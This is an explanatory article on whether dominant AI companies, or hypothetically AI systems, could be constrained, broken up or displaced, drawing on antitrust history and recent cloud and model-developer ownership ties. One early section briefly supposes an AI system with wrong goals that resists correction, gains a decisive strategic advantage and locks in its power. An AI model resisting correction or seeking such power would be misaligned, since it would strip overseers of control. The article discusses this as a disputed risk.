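# Whether dominant AI firms or systems can be constrained, broken up or displaced, and by what means

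## What dominance means and who holds it in AI

A few companies design the chips, run the data centres and train the models behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), and some researchers worry that an AI system might one day hold power itself. Whether anyone could limit or remove such power once entrenched is a question in AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and agreements might steer AI. Entrenched power has been limited or removed before. American courts split up the oil and tobacco trusts, the British Crown took India from the East India Company, European rulers seized Church lands, and colonial subjects made empires too costly to keep. The main ways to limit or remove an AI company's power are still court orders, state seizure, refusal to cooperate, rivalry and the loss of physical supplies.

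### Three senses of dominance

Dominance is a position from which a firm, a state or an AI system can ignore rivals, customers and regulators for a long time with little harm to itself. This definition is strict, and people often use the word for weaker positions.

People who call an AI firm dominant most often mean that it has a large market share. Share is easy to measure but is fairly weak evidence of dominance by itself, because a company with most of the sales in a market still has to please its customers if they can quickly switch suppliers.

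Control of an input that others cannot replace is a stronger position, and even a firm with modest sales can hold it. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) give an example in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. In mid-2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cut off Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Claude, after reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI might buy it. Other companies' models were on sale at the time, so Anthropic had only partial control over Windsurf. If there had been no substitute, Anthropic could have put Windsurf out of business.

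Dominance can also mean the ability to defy a government. A monopolist with an irreplaceable product may still pay its fines and obey injunctions. A firm can defy a government when the government cannot enforce its orders, or depends on the firm too heavily to dare. The East India Company, which kept its own army and collected its own taxes, came closer to this than any modern software company has. This sense matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe, because a court or legislature can still deal with a monopolist that obeys the law.

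### Firms and AI systems as holders

A firm that owns AI systems could hold a dominant position, and so could an AI system acting on its own. Here, a system acts on its own if it pursues goals that its owner did not set and would stop it from pursuing if the owner could.

People can put pressure on a firm through its directors, staff, bank accounts and registered address. AI could weaken the pressure that comes from inside. If a company's systems do work that once took thousands of engineers, officials or soldiers, the few people at its head no longer need the consent of those thousands and could carry out plans that many of them would have refused. Even an honest mistake would do lasting damage if it were large enough and nobody outside the company could force a change of course.

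Developers shape an AI system's goals through training rather than writing them by hand. They then test how the system behaves, but the tests can miss things. A system that ended up with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching them. In the worst version of this argument, the system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all its opponents together. The result would be lock-in, a situation in which nobody can change a power or its goals from inside or outside. A firm or a state could also produce lock-in.

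Both arguments depend on the assumption that correction has become impossible, which is the part people dispute. The two cases can overlap, for instance if a company keeps a misbehaving system running because it earns money. As of late 2026, no AI system is known to hold a dominant position, so the only measurable candidates are companies.

### Constraining, breaking up and displacing

Constraining a dominant organisation means limiting what it may do without changing its ownership or breaking up its assets. Congress did this to American railroads when it required them to serve all shippers on fair terms. Lawyers call a court order that imposes such limits a behavioural remedy.

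Breaking up an organization means dividing its assets among separate owners, as the US Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911. An order that changes ownership is called a structural remedy, and it is usually a forced sale, or divestiture.

To displace a firm or system is to take away its leading position, whether or not it survives. Apple and Google displaced Nokia in mobile phones without a court's help, and Nokia is still in business. Breaking up or constraining a company does not necessarily displace it, since the pieces of a broken-up company may each go on leading their own markets, and a constrained company may keep its lead for decades.

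### Compute, weights and open-weight models

An AI company's assets differ from Standard Oil's, and the difference affects every one of these remedies. The best public account of AI companies' assets is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The staff made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law.

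Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, along with the data centres and power those chips need. Training means repeatedly passing enormous amounts of text or other data through the chips and adjusting the model to improve its outputs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to be $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of results now depended mostly on how much computing power a developer could use. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, therefore needs to own data centres or rent capacity in someone else's.

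All this spending produces a file of model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's outputs. Anyone with the file and enough chips can copy the model and run it. Unlike an oil company that sells a refinery, a developer that hands over its weights may still have a copy.

Most leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. This lets them change the model, raise the price or cut a customer off, as happened to Windsurf. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download. Publication spreads control widely and cannot be undone, which makes an open-weight model useful against a dominant firm but very hard to recall if it turns out to be dangerous. In January 2025, none of the flagship models from the companies in the FTC's study was open-weight.

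### The layers of the industry

The FTC's staff divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Different companies lead in each, though some names recur.

The American company Nvidia is the main designer of AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. It kept roughly 75 cents of each dollar of sales as gross profit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A margin that high suggests customers have few alternatives. Part of the reason is that many AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform, which works only with Nvidia's chips.

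Still, the largest cloud companies bought more than half of those data-centre products, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all design their own AI chips. When the FTC's staff wrote, outsiders could only rent those chips through the designer's cloud. Google has since begun selling its chips to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Nvidia probably comes closest to controlling an input that others cannot replace, but its biggest customers are developing alternatives.

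Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market analyst Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, when the market was worth $168 billion. Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% in a year and Microsoft's from 20% to 19%, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%. Synergy's top ten also included two newcomers that train their own models: SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, with 3%, and Anthropic with 2%. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the quarter, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion. These businesses belong to much larger companies. On 16 November 2026 the stock market valued Alphabet, Google's parent, at $3.49 trillion and Amazon at $2.79 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

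Ramzanali and Wheeler name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of models. Reliable market-share figures are hard to find, partly because people can download open-weight models without paying, and the leading model changes often. Ramzanali and Wheeler put payments for access to models at over $37 billion in 2025, citing the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, but that figure may include other business spending on AI.

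Valuations are firmer, at least for Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon's and Google's stakes were together worth more than $300 billion at $83 a share, which implies a little over $1 trillion for the whole company. The comparable figure for OpenAI dates from its restructuring in October 2025, which left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, valued at $135 billion. That implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI at the time.

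Applications are the products people use directly, such as chatbots, coding tools and medical software. Thousands of small companies work at this layer. Nearly all the AI start-ups in one well-known American training programme in summer 2025 relied on the three big model builders. Those builders also sell applications. Anthropic markets its own coding agent, OpenAI has been buying application companies, and Google has put its Gemini models into search, email and maps. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026).

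### Who owns a share of whom

The layers are less competitive than they look, because companies in one layer own parts of companies in another. Such a stake is called a crossholding when the two companies are also customer and supplier, or rivals. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are often customers, suppliers and rivals of the developers they have invested in, all at the same time.

By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public reports compiled by the FTC. In return, the cloud companies received equity and, to varying degrees, shares of revenue, consultation rights and periods of exclusivity. The developers also promised to spend a large part of the money renting computing power from their investors, which then record the rent as revenue. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending".

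Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, describes another accounting loop, in which investors can book a rise in a developer's valuation as income without selling anything. Anthropic's rising valuation added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings this way in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. Sharma argues that such ties could spread one firm's failure to all the others.

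OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising, as *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) points out. It was also almost three-quarters of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the start of 2025, although this is revenue before the cost of the data centres that earn it. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% by September 2026. TechCrunch has reported that OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but neither company has confirmed the percentage.

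After Anthropic's public offering, Amazon owns 14.7% of the company and Google owns 13.7%. Amazon lent much of its early money as notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, and converting all of them would have given it 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock alongside the offering. Microsoft thus has money in both OpenAI and its closest rival.

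It is less clear how much control this provides. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), an essay by the law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy, argues that the leading AI developers depend on the incumbents they might otherwise displace, and that the incumbents have reason to prevent that displacement. But Anthropic's voting rules suggest that Amazon and Google have limited control over it. Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to the founders was due to hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

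The suppliers' leverage seems to lie in their contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, and that sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon and Google could hurt Anthropic badly without using any shareholder vote, but they would also hurt themselves, since Anthropic is a large customer and a valuable asset. None of these companies looks able to ignore the others for long, so none is dominant in the full sense. It is harder to tell what they might be able to ignore as a group.

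### Four questions for every means

Sharma wants antitrust enforcers to make the cloud companies unwind these stakes. This proposal is a convenient example for trying out four questions that apply to any means of dealing with a dominant body.

- Who can use it? In the United States, mainly the FTC or the Department of Justice, and only if a judge agrees. Workers and customers would have to turn to other means, such as withdrawal of cooperation, the refusal of workers, subjects, users or suppliers to do what a power needs from them.
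- What does it require of the target? Very little in this case. Shares are entries in a register, and a court can supervise their sale. An order to hand over or delete model weights would demand much more, because it relies on the company to be honest about its copies. Against an AI system acting on its own account, a court order may achieve nothing unless someone can still switch the system off.
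- How long does it take? The FTC's study alone ran for a year, from January 2024 to January 2025, and it was only a study. By October 2026 Amazon's $8 billion in Anthropic had become $18 billion. A means that takes five years may be quick enough for an oil company and far too slow for an industry that doubles its sales in one.
- What is left of the target afterwards? After a forced sale of the stakes, Anthropic would still have its models, its staff and its customers. It would presumably still owe Amazon's cloud $110 billion of business as well, so the sale would end Amazon's claim on Anthropic's profits and leave Anthropic's dependence on Amazon's data centres much as it was.

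## Breaking up companies by court order and by statute

American courts have ordered companies to break up since the early twentieth century, and the US Congress and the Allied occupiers of Germany each broke up companies on a large scale by other means. Some of these companies were among the largest in the world at the time. Economists disagree about the results, partly because they measure different things. The same breakup can leave prices unchanged, enrich shareholders and be followed by a run of new inventions, and something close to that seems to have happened with Standard Oil.

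### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company in Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, at first mostly into kerosene for lamps. It grew by buying rivals and striking hard bargains with the railroads. State laws generally stopped one corporation from owning another, so in 1882 the owners set up a trust. Shareholders in dozens of oil companies handed their shares to a small board of trustees, who voted them together and paid each shareholder a portion of the pooled profits. The companies remained legally separate, but the trustees ran them all. After an Ohio court ruled against the trust, the owners rebuilt it in New Jersey as a holding company, which mainly exists to own shares in other companies.

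Congress had meanwhile passed the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section bans agreements that restrain trade, and its second makes it an offence to monopolise a market. Being large is not illegal. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) explains that the government must prove that a firm has power over prices and that it got this power through acts meant to shut competitors out.

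The federal government sued Standard Oil in November 1906 and rejected a settlement offer in 1907, according to the economist Bittlingmayer. A lower court ruled for the government in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision on 15 May 1911. The judges objected particularly to the New Jersey holding company, which they saw as a set of potential competitors brought together so that they would not compete.

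The court ordered the New Jersey parent to distribute its shares in its subsidiaries to its own shareholders. Someone who owned 1% of the parent before the ruling therefore owned 1% of each of 34 companies after it, counting the parent (Crandall's count is 38). No refinery changed hands. The court also barred any one company from controlling the rest, but at first the same people owned them all.

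The court split Standard Oil along the lines of its existing subsidiaries, so the pieces were also an odd assortment. Ten were refiners, mostly too far apart to compete for the same customers. Standard of California had pipelines and a sales network, while Standard of Kansas had neither. South Penn Oil pumped crude but had no pipelines.

Standard was already losing ground by then, as Crandall's figures show.

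| Standard's share of the US market | 1899 | By 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery capacity | 82% | 64% |
| Kerosene | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline | 85% | 66% |
| Fuel oil | 85% | 31% |

Standard Oil's share of refining was already falling before the 1911 breakup, mainly because new oil was discovered. The fields of Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California produced 7% of American crude in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. Standard had controlled the older fields through its pipelines. The new fields were too big to control this way, and some were close to the sea, so rivals such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company could build their own pipelines. After the breakup, the successor companies' combined share of refining kept falling, to about 50% in 1920. Crandall puts the rate of decline at 2.0% a year before 1911 and 2.7% a year afterwards, so the breakup may have sped up the decline a little.

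Standard Oil shareholders' holdings gained 47% in the year after the breakup, against 7.6% for the Dow Jones industrial average, according to Nader in *‘Trustbusting’ Helps Consumers*. *TITAN AGONISTES* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) notes that Rockefeller's personal fortune tripled.

Several economists have used share prices to test whether investors expected the breakup to hurt profits. A share price reflects expected profits, so news that a court will destroy a profitable monopoly should lower it. Burns (1977), in *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting*, applied this test to the trusts. By Crandall's account, Burns found that Standard's shares gained more after the 1911 ruling than they had lost when the government announced its suit, and concluded that investors thought the decree harmless.

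Crandall repeated the test with monthly data. He used the years before the suit to estimate how Standard's shares normally moved with the market, then compared their actual returns with what that pattern predicted. The shares returned 10.9 percentage points less than predicted in the month of the suit, 3.8 points less in the month of the lower court's decision and 2.0 points less in the month of the Supreme Court's. They soon recovered about half of the first loss and all of the second, and Crandall puts the overall loss at around 8%. Reksulak and colleagues found no statistically significant effect.

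The monopoly may have survived in practice, since the owners had not changed. Crandall suggests instead that Standard had little monopoly left to lose in the markets that were growing. Cars must also have helped, because the price of gasoline nearly doubled between 1909 and 1917, enriching anyone who owned a refinery. The share prices don't show which of these mattered most, but they do show that a breakup of this kind is a poor way to reduce the wealth of a company's owners, or whatever political influence comes with it.

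Some of the pieces later recombined. Standard Oil of New Jersey became Exxon, Standard Oil of New York became Mobil, and the two merged in 1999. Shaxson and Godfrey (2024) blame this on the weakening of American antitrust enforcement from the 1980s onwards in *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm*, a report for a group that campaigns for breakups.

### AT&T

AT&T was the parent company of the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network. In 1974 it was the country's largest private employer, with about a million staff, and its revenue equalled 1.7% of US economic output. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts its market share at more than 85% in local calls, 85% in long-distance calls and 82% in telephone equipment.

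Bell's local network gave it power over the long-distance and telephone equipment markets. A rival long-distance company could not complete a call unless Bell's local company connected it to the customer's line, and a rival manufacturer could not sell a telephone that Bell refused to connect. Bell had a motive to refuse, because regulators held down its local rates and it could make more money by keeping competitors out of businesses where the rules were looser.

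The Department of Justice sued AT&T in November 1974, and the trial began in 1981. On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local operating companies, which became seven regional firms known as the Baby Bells. AT&T kept the long-distance lines, the equipment maker Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories, its research arm. The settlement required the Baby Bells to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and barred them from making equipment. The separation took effect on 1 January 1984. Shaxson and Godfrey report that managers divided up 24,000 buildings, 177,000 vehicles and 70 million customer accounts in two years.

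The Bell System could be split between local and long-distance service because the two were already partly separate. The 22 local operating companies had existed in some form since the 1890s and had a good deal of independence. State regulators oversaw them, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw long-distance service. A long-distance call also passed between the local and long-distance networks at a definite point, where one company could hand it over to another.

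Separating the local networks from the rest of AT&T was useful as well as convenient. Few people at the time thought it sensible to build several local networks side by side, but several companies could compete in long-distance calls and in equipment. Once the local networks had separate owners, those owners had no reason to favour AT&T. The Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

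Long-distance rates fell by 5% to 6% in the first year after the breakup, but local rates rose enough to more than cancel out the savings, according to *A History of Failure*, a paper against breakups from the American Action Forum, a think tank. By the end of the decade, long-distance calls were much cheaper and local calls somewhat cheaper, but households made more calls, so their total spending hardly changed.

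Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect of Bell's breakup on invention by comparing all 232 fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 neighbouring fields in which it had received fewer. In digital transmission, for instance, they counted data switching networks (22 Bell patents) as an affected field and cryptography (one Bell patent) as a comparison field. Patenting in the two groups moved together until 1981 and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19.0% more patents a year in the affected fields than would be expected from the comparison fields (95% confidence interval 7.0% to 31.1%). That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

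Other companies accounted for the rise. About half of it came from firms that already held patents in closely related fields, so it seems that competitors had the right skills but had lacked the opportunity to use them. Patenting by Bell's successors fell by 24% relative to a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted mix of companies whose patenting had tracked Bell's before 1982, but the number of their most heavily cited patents rose. The 24% figure is somewhat uncertain because IBM makes up 49% of the mix, and the government dropped a long-running antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If IBM patented more as a result, the comparison would exaggerate Bell's decline.

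Changes in patent law could also explain the overall rise in patenting. Software patents became available in 1981, and Congress created a new appeals court for patent cases in 1982. But the increase is still 16.1% without software and data patents. Telecommunications companies also raised their research spending in 1983, from about 4% of sales to about 6%, which suggests they weren't merely filing more patents. Foreign manufacturers gained too. The US had a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a deficit of $2.6 billion by 1988.

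Watzinger and Schnitzer ran a similar comparison for Standard Oil and found that oil-related patents rose 14.9% after 1911 (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%). This result is weaker because of how they identified oil-related fields. Patent records from before 1910 rarely name the company, so they counted a field as oil-related if any patent filed in it between 1931 and 1940 had the word "oil" in its title or owner's name. Fields that had grown quickly since 1911 for any reason, such as the spread of the car, were more likely to meet that test.

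### The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935

Both of those breakups began with an accusation that the company had broken the law. Congress used the Public Utility Holding Company Act to break up the owners of the American electricity and gas industries without accusing any particular company of an offence.

By the early 1930s a small number of holding companies controlled most of the country's private electricity supply, often through several layers of ownership. Each layer reduced the money needed for control. If a power company has $100 of voting shares, and half of them are enough to control it, buying control directly costs $50. If a holding company owns those shares and nothing else, an investor can control the holding company, and so the power company, for $25. With three holding companies stacked one above another, the cost falls to $6.25. State regulators could supervise the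 power company but had little authority over the people at the top, who were often in another state.

The Act gave the job of dismantling these pyramids to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. Each holding company could generally keep only one integrated system, meaning power plants and lines that could run as a single network in one region, along with closely related businesses. Under the simplification rule, it also had to remove unnecessary layers, so that no more than two levels of holding company stood above any operating utility. Companies could propose their own plans, which the SEC reviewed and a federal court could enforce.

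The breakups took a long time. Many companies refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1938, and the Court did not uphold the breakup provisions until 1946. The SEC finished most of the work in the early 1950s. The number of registered holding companies fell from a little over 200 in the late 1930s to about 20 two decades later. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

The owners did not suffer much in this case either. Nader reports that utility shares rose much more than the market average in the 15 years after 1935. However, he favours breakups, and the shares started from Depression lows. The Act is probably the closest precedent for a law against crossholdings between cloud companies and AI developers, because it targeted a pattern of ownership and did not require proof of misconduct.

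### IG Farben

After the Second World War, the Allies decided to break up IG Farben, mainly for political reasons. Formed in 1925 from several of Germany's largest chemical companies, it was the biggest chemical company in the world. Its inventors produced 5.8% of all patents by German inventors and up to 16.5% of those in chemistry. The company was essential to the Nazi war economy and deeply involved in the concentration camp at Auschwitz. In 1952 the Allies split it into three large successors, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, and about a dozen smaller firms, largely along the borders of their occupation zones.

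Those borders had little to do with chemistry, which makes the effects of the breakup easier to study. In an ordinary antitrust case the government picks its target because of market conditions, so it is hard to separate the effects of the breakup from the effects of those conditions. *Competition and Innovation* (Poege, 2022) examines how much concentration would have fallen in each field of chemical technology if the 1952 split had happened before the war. In some fields one successor would have inherited nearly everything, so the split would have changed little. In others, IG Farben's inventors were spread among the future successors.

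Before 1952, patenting followed similar trends in the fields where the breakup of IG Farben reduced concentration and in other fields. It then rose strongly and persistently in the fields where concentration had fallen. Most of the increase came from German firms with no connection to IG Farben. Patenting by IG Farben's successors also rose, unlike patenting at Bell. Average patent quality dipped just after the breakup but recovered within a few years.

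The end of exclusion does not seem to be the main reason for the gains. Poege argues that if it were, the gains should have come mostly from firms that did not compete directly with IG Farben, but direct competitors also patented more. He thinks the successors did more research once they had to compete, and that other firms then built on their ideas. War damage, the dismantling of factories and the division of Germany could distort the comparison, but Poege controls for them, and most would have affected the whole chemical industry rather than just the fields where IG Farben's researchers had been spread out.

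The breakup may also have lowered prices. *Discussion of “Competition and Innovation”* (Ederer, 2021), a commentary on an earlier version of the work, lists new suppliers and falling prices among that version's findings. Ederer admits that he is "incredibly biased in favor of this paper".

### The dispute over the record

Crandall, who was a consultant to Microsoft when he wrote, believes that nearly all of this effort was wasted. He found 336 civil monopolisation cases between 1890 and 1996 that the government won or settled, 63 of which ended in a divestiture or the dissolution of an organisation. He looked closely at the best-known cases and found signs of higher output or lower prices only after the AT&T breakup, where he thinks a simple regulation could have achieved the same result. The American Action Forum takes the same view and relies heavily on his work.

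The sceptics' best example is probably American Tobacco, which made 86% of American cigarettes in 1910. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it dissolved, and the lower court divided most of the cigarette business among three companies. American Tobacco kept brands with 37% of national output, Liggett & Myers received 28% and P. Lorillard 15%. The American Action Forum reports that the three did not compete on price and that tobacco farmers were paid no more than before. Three big companies with established brands can easily see that a price war would hurt them all, so they don't need a secret agreement to avoid one.

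Crandall's evidence on Standard Oil is less convincing. He used a regression to test whether American crude oil output or prices changed after 1911, allowing for economic growth and the new oil fields. It showed no clear effect on prices and a slight fall in output. But even the longer version covers only 29 years, six of them after the breakup. The estimated increase in the price of crude is about 50 cents a barrel in 1958 dollars, with a standard error of about 57 cents, so the test could have missed a large effect in either direction. Standard was also mainly a buyer of crude. It sold kerosene and gasoline, and Crandall says he lacked the yearly prices to run the same test on those.

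Crandall's stronger point is that new competitors had already weakened Standard Oil before the court acted. This is true, though the law may have contributed to that too. States filed at least 20 actions against Standard between 1904 and 1906 alone. In a footnote, Crandall cites the historian Joseph Pratt's view that Texas antitrust law kept Standard from extending its power into the Gulf fields, but he does not pursue it. If Pratt is right, the oil industry became competitive partly because governments were already using antitrust law against Standard.

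The disagreement over AT&T is about whether a rule would have been enough without a breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that the FCC had tried for decades to encourage competition through regulation, and an earlier antitrust settlement had forced Bell to license its existing patents for free. They still find a large rise in invention after the breakup. Crandall himself says that the FCC tried and failed to regulate the connections between Bell and its rivals in the 1970s.

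The 1982 settlement combined a change of ownership with a rule requiring equal access for long-distance carriers, so nobody can fully separate the effects of the two. But the change of ownership seems to explain why the Baby Bells bought less equipment from Western Electric, since the equal-access rule did not require them to do so.

Kwoka and Valletti (2021), in *Unscrambling the eggs*, write that governments and companies have pulled merged companies apart many times, in reply to the objection that doing so is like unscrambling eggs. Kwoka and Valletti (2022) add that regulators have broken up hundreds of firms in telecommunications, electricity, rail and other industries, and that companies split off parts of themselves almost as often as they merge. They also argue that large companies built through mergers have fault lines along which a court could divide them, and that a breakup is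 more likely to succeed than rules on conduct.

The cases above support their view that breakups are feasible. AT&T was about as large and complicated as a company could be, and its managers divided it in two years without interrupting telephone service. Voluntary divestitures are weaker evidence, because managers choose what to sell and rarely sell whatever gives the company its market power. A forced breakup has to target that source of power, against managers who would rather it failed. Even the sales that regulators require before approving a merger have not always worked, according to *Breaking up mergers after the fact* (2023), by the economic consultancy Charles River Associates. Kwoka and Valletti's later paper, *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (2025), acknowledges that divestitures often seem impractical once a merger is complete, so many harmful mergers go uncorrected.

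The sceptics seem right that several famous breakups did little for prices, at least in the short run, but they seem wrong to conclude that breakups generally achieve nothing. The effect on innovation has been studied for only three breakups, and the studies suggest that all three increased it. That is a small number of cases, and the Standard Oil study is shaky.

### What the successful breakups had in common

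Breaking up a company was much easier when its assets were easy to separate. Standard Oil and the utility groups already consisted of separately named companies, and Bell had its 22 local companies. IG Farben had at least 25 research laboratories across Germany, and almost all of its central factories made a broad range of chemicals, so each large successor could start as a working company.

American Tobacco was much harder to divide. A single department bought leaf for the whole firm, and managers had assigned factories to particular products regardless of who had once owned them. The government and the company needed eight months to negotiate how to divide it. The judge in the United Shoe Machinery case refused to break up the company, a dominant maker of equipment for shoe factories, because it had only one plant.

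Firms that grew from within tend to be harder to divide, as United Shoe was. Only three of the 63 divestitures and dissolutions in Crandall's count involved a single firm whose position did not rest on mergers or collusion. Chicago Booth's *If Big Tech Is a Problem, What’s the Solution?* recounts the economist Fiona Scott Morton's argument that splitting Facebook's users by surname, with A to G at one company and H to P at another, would frustrate everyone and create little competition. A frontier developer with one main model and one research team may be easier to divide than United Shoe, because a court could give each successor a copy of the model weights but could not have copied a shoe-machinery factory.

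A breakup also needed political support that outlasted the case. The government sued AT&T under President Ford, continued under President Carter and settled under President Reagan, even though others in Reagan's administration, including the Defense Department, pressed for an easier settlement. William Baxter, the official in charge, said he would litigate "to the eyeballs", and he secured the breakup. The government's suit against IBM ran from 1969 to 1982 and ended without any remedy. By then IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered when the case began. In 2000 a judge ordered that Microsoft be split, but the company was never broken up.

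In *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, Müller describes how the Americans wanted to divide IG Farben into many companies so that business could not dominate the new West German state. Even as an occupying power, they had to compromise when West German officials and business leaders resisted, and the country ended up with three large chemical companies.

Finally, someone had to supervise the division and its aftermath. The SEC oversaw the utility companies and had years to examine each plan. After the AT&T settlement, a federal district court handled most of the supervision, alongside the FCC and state regulators. The Baby Bells asked the court for exemptions from its restrictions 35 to 40 times a year. By 1993 the average pending request was about four years old, while the industry's technology was changing quickly. Congress ended the arrangement in 1996. Standard Oil's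 successors had no comparable supervisor after 1911, even though the same shareholders owned them all.

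## Antitrust law and separation rules applied to AI firms

Microsoft avoided a breakup because an appeals court in 2001 raised the standard of proof for ordering one, and two judges have since applied the same standard to Google. Their rulings are probably the best guide to how an American court would treat a dominant AI developer.

### The Microsoft test

In 2000 a trial judge in Washington ruled that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its Windows monopoly. He ordered it to split into an operating system company and an applications company, without holding a hearing on whether the split made sense. The D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, but it cancelled the split and sent the case back, which ended with rules on Microsoft's conduct.

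The appeals judges ruled that to prove a monopolist broke the law, the government only has to show that the company's conduct "reasonably appears capable" of helping to create or keep the monopoly. Nobody can know how the market would have developed without that conduct, and the judges thought this uncertainty should count against the company that caused it. But to order a breakup, they required "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly.

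In the government's case over its search engine, Google argued that proving causation meant proving that it would have lost its position if it had obeyed the law. Judge Amit Mehta rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) because such proof is close to impossible. He instead used a sliding scale from the later stages of the Microsoft case, under which a more drastic remedy requires stronger evidence of causation.

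Even on Mehta's reading, it is hard to break up a monopolist whose product is better than its rivals'. Suppose a company would have won 70% of a market on the quality of its product, and illegal contracts raised its share to 90%. The contracts harmed its rivals, but a judge could reasonably conclude that the company had earned most of its dominance, and would then limit the contracts and leave the company intact. An AI developer with the best model could make the same defence.

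Courts are more willing to order a sale when a company gained its position through acquisitions. The Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and undoing the purchase is the obvious remedy. In 1961 the Supreme Court required the chemical company du Pont to give up its roughly 23% stake in General Motors. Judge Mehta distinguished that case from Google's partly because Google had built its Chrome browser itself.

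### Google's search monopoly

The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the exclusive default. Google paid these companies more than $26 billion in 2021.

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, which accounts for about 20% of American searches through its default setting. In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order the sale. He accepted that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly, but so had its better results, investment and brand. He could not attribute enough of the dominance to the illegal conduct to justify a sale. He also thought the remedy did not fit the offence, since Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to break the law. More than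 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the browser depends on Google's data centres, security systems and engineers. Even the government's economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

Generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images, contributed to Mehta's decision to let Google keep paying for default positions, though it does not appear among his reasons for letting Google keep Chrome. The government wanted to ban the payments entirely, and Mehta agreed that a ban could help competition. He refused mainly because it could hurt companies that rely partly on Google's money, such as the browser maker Mozilla, and through them consumers. But he added that AI companies were raising hundreds of billions of dollars and were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except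 perhaps Microsoft. This made him more comfortable allowing the payments, though he said he might reconsider if competition did not return.

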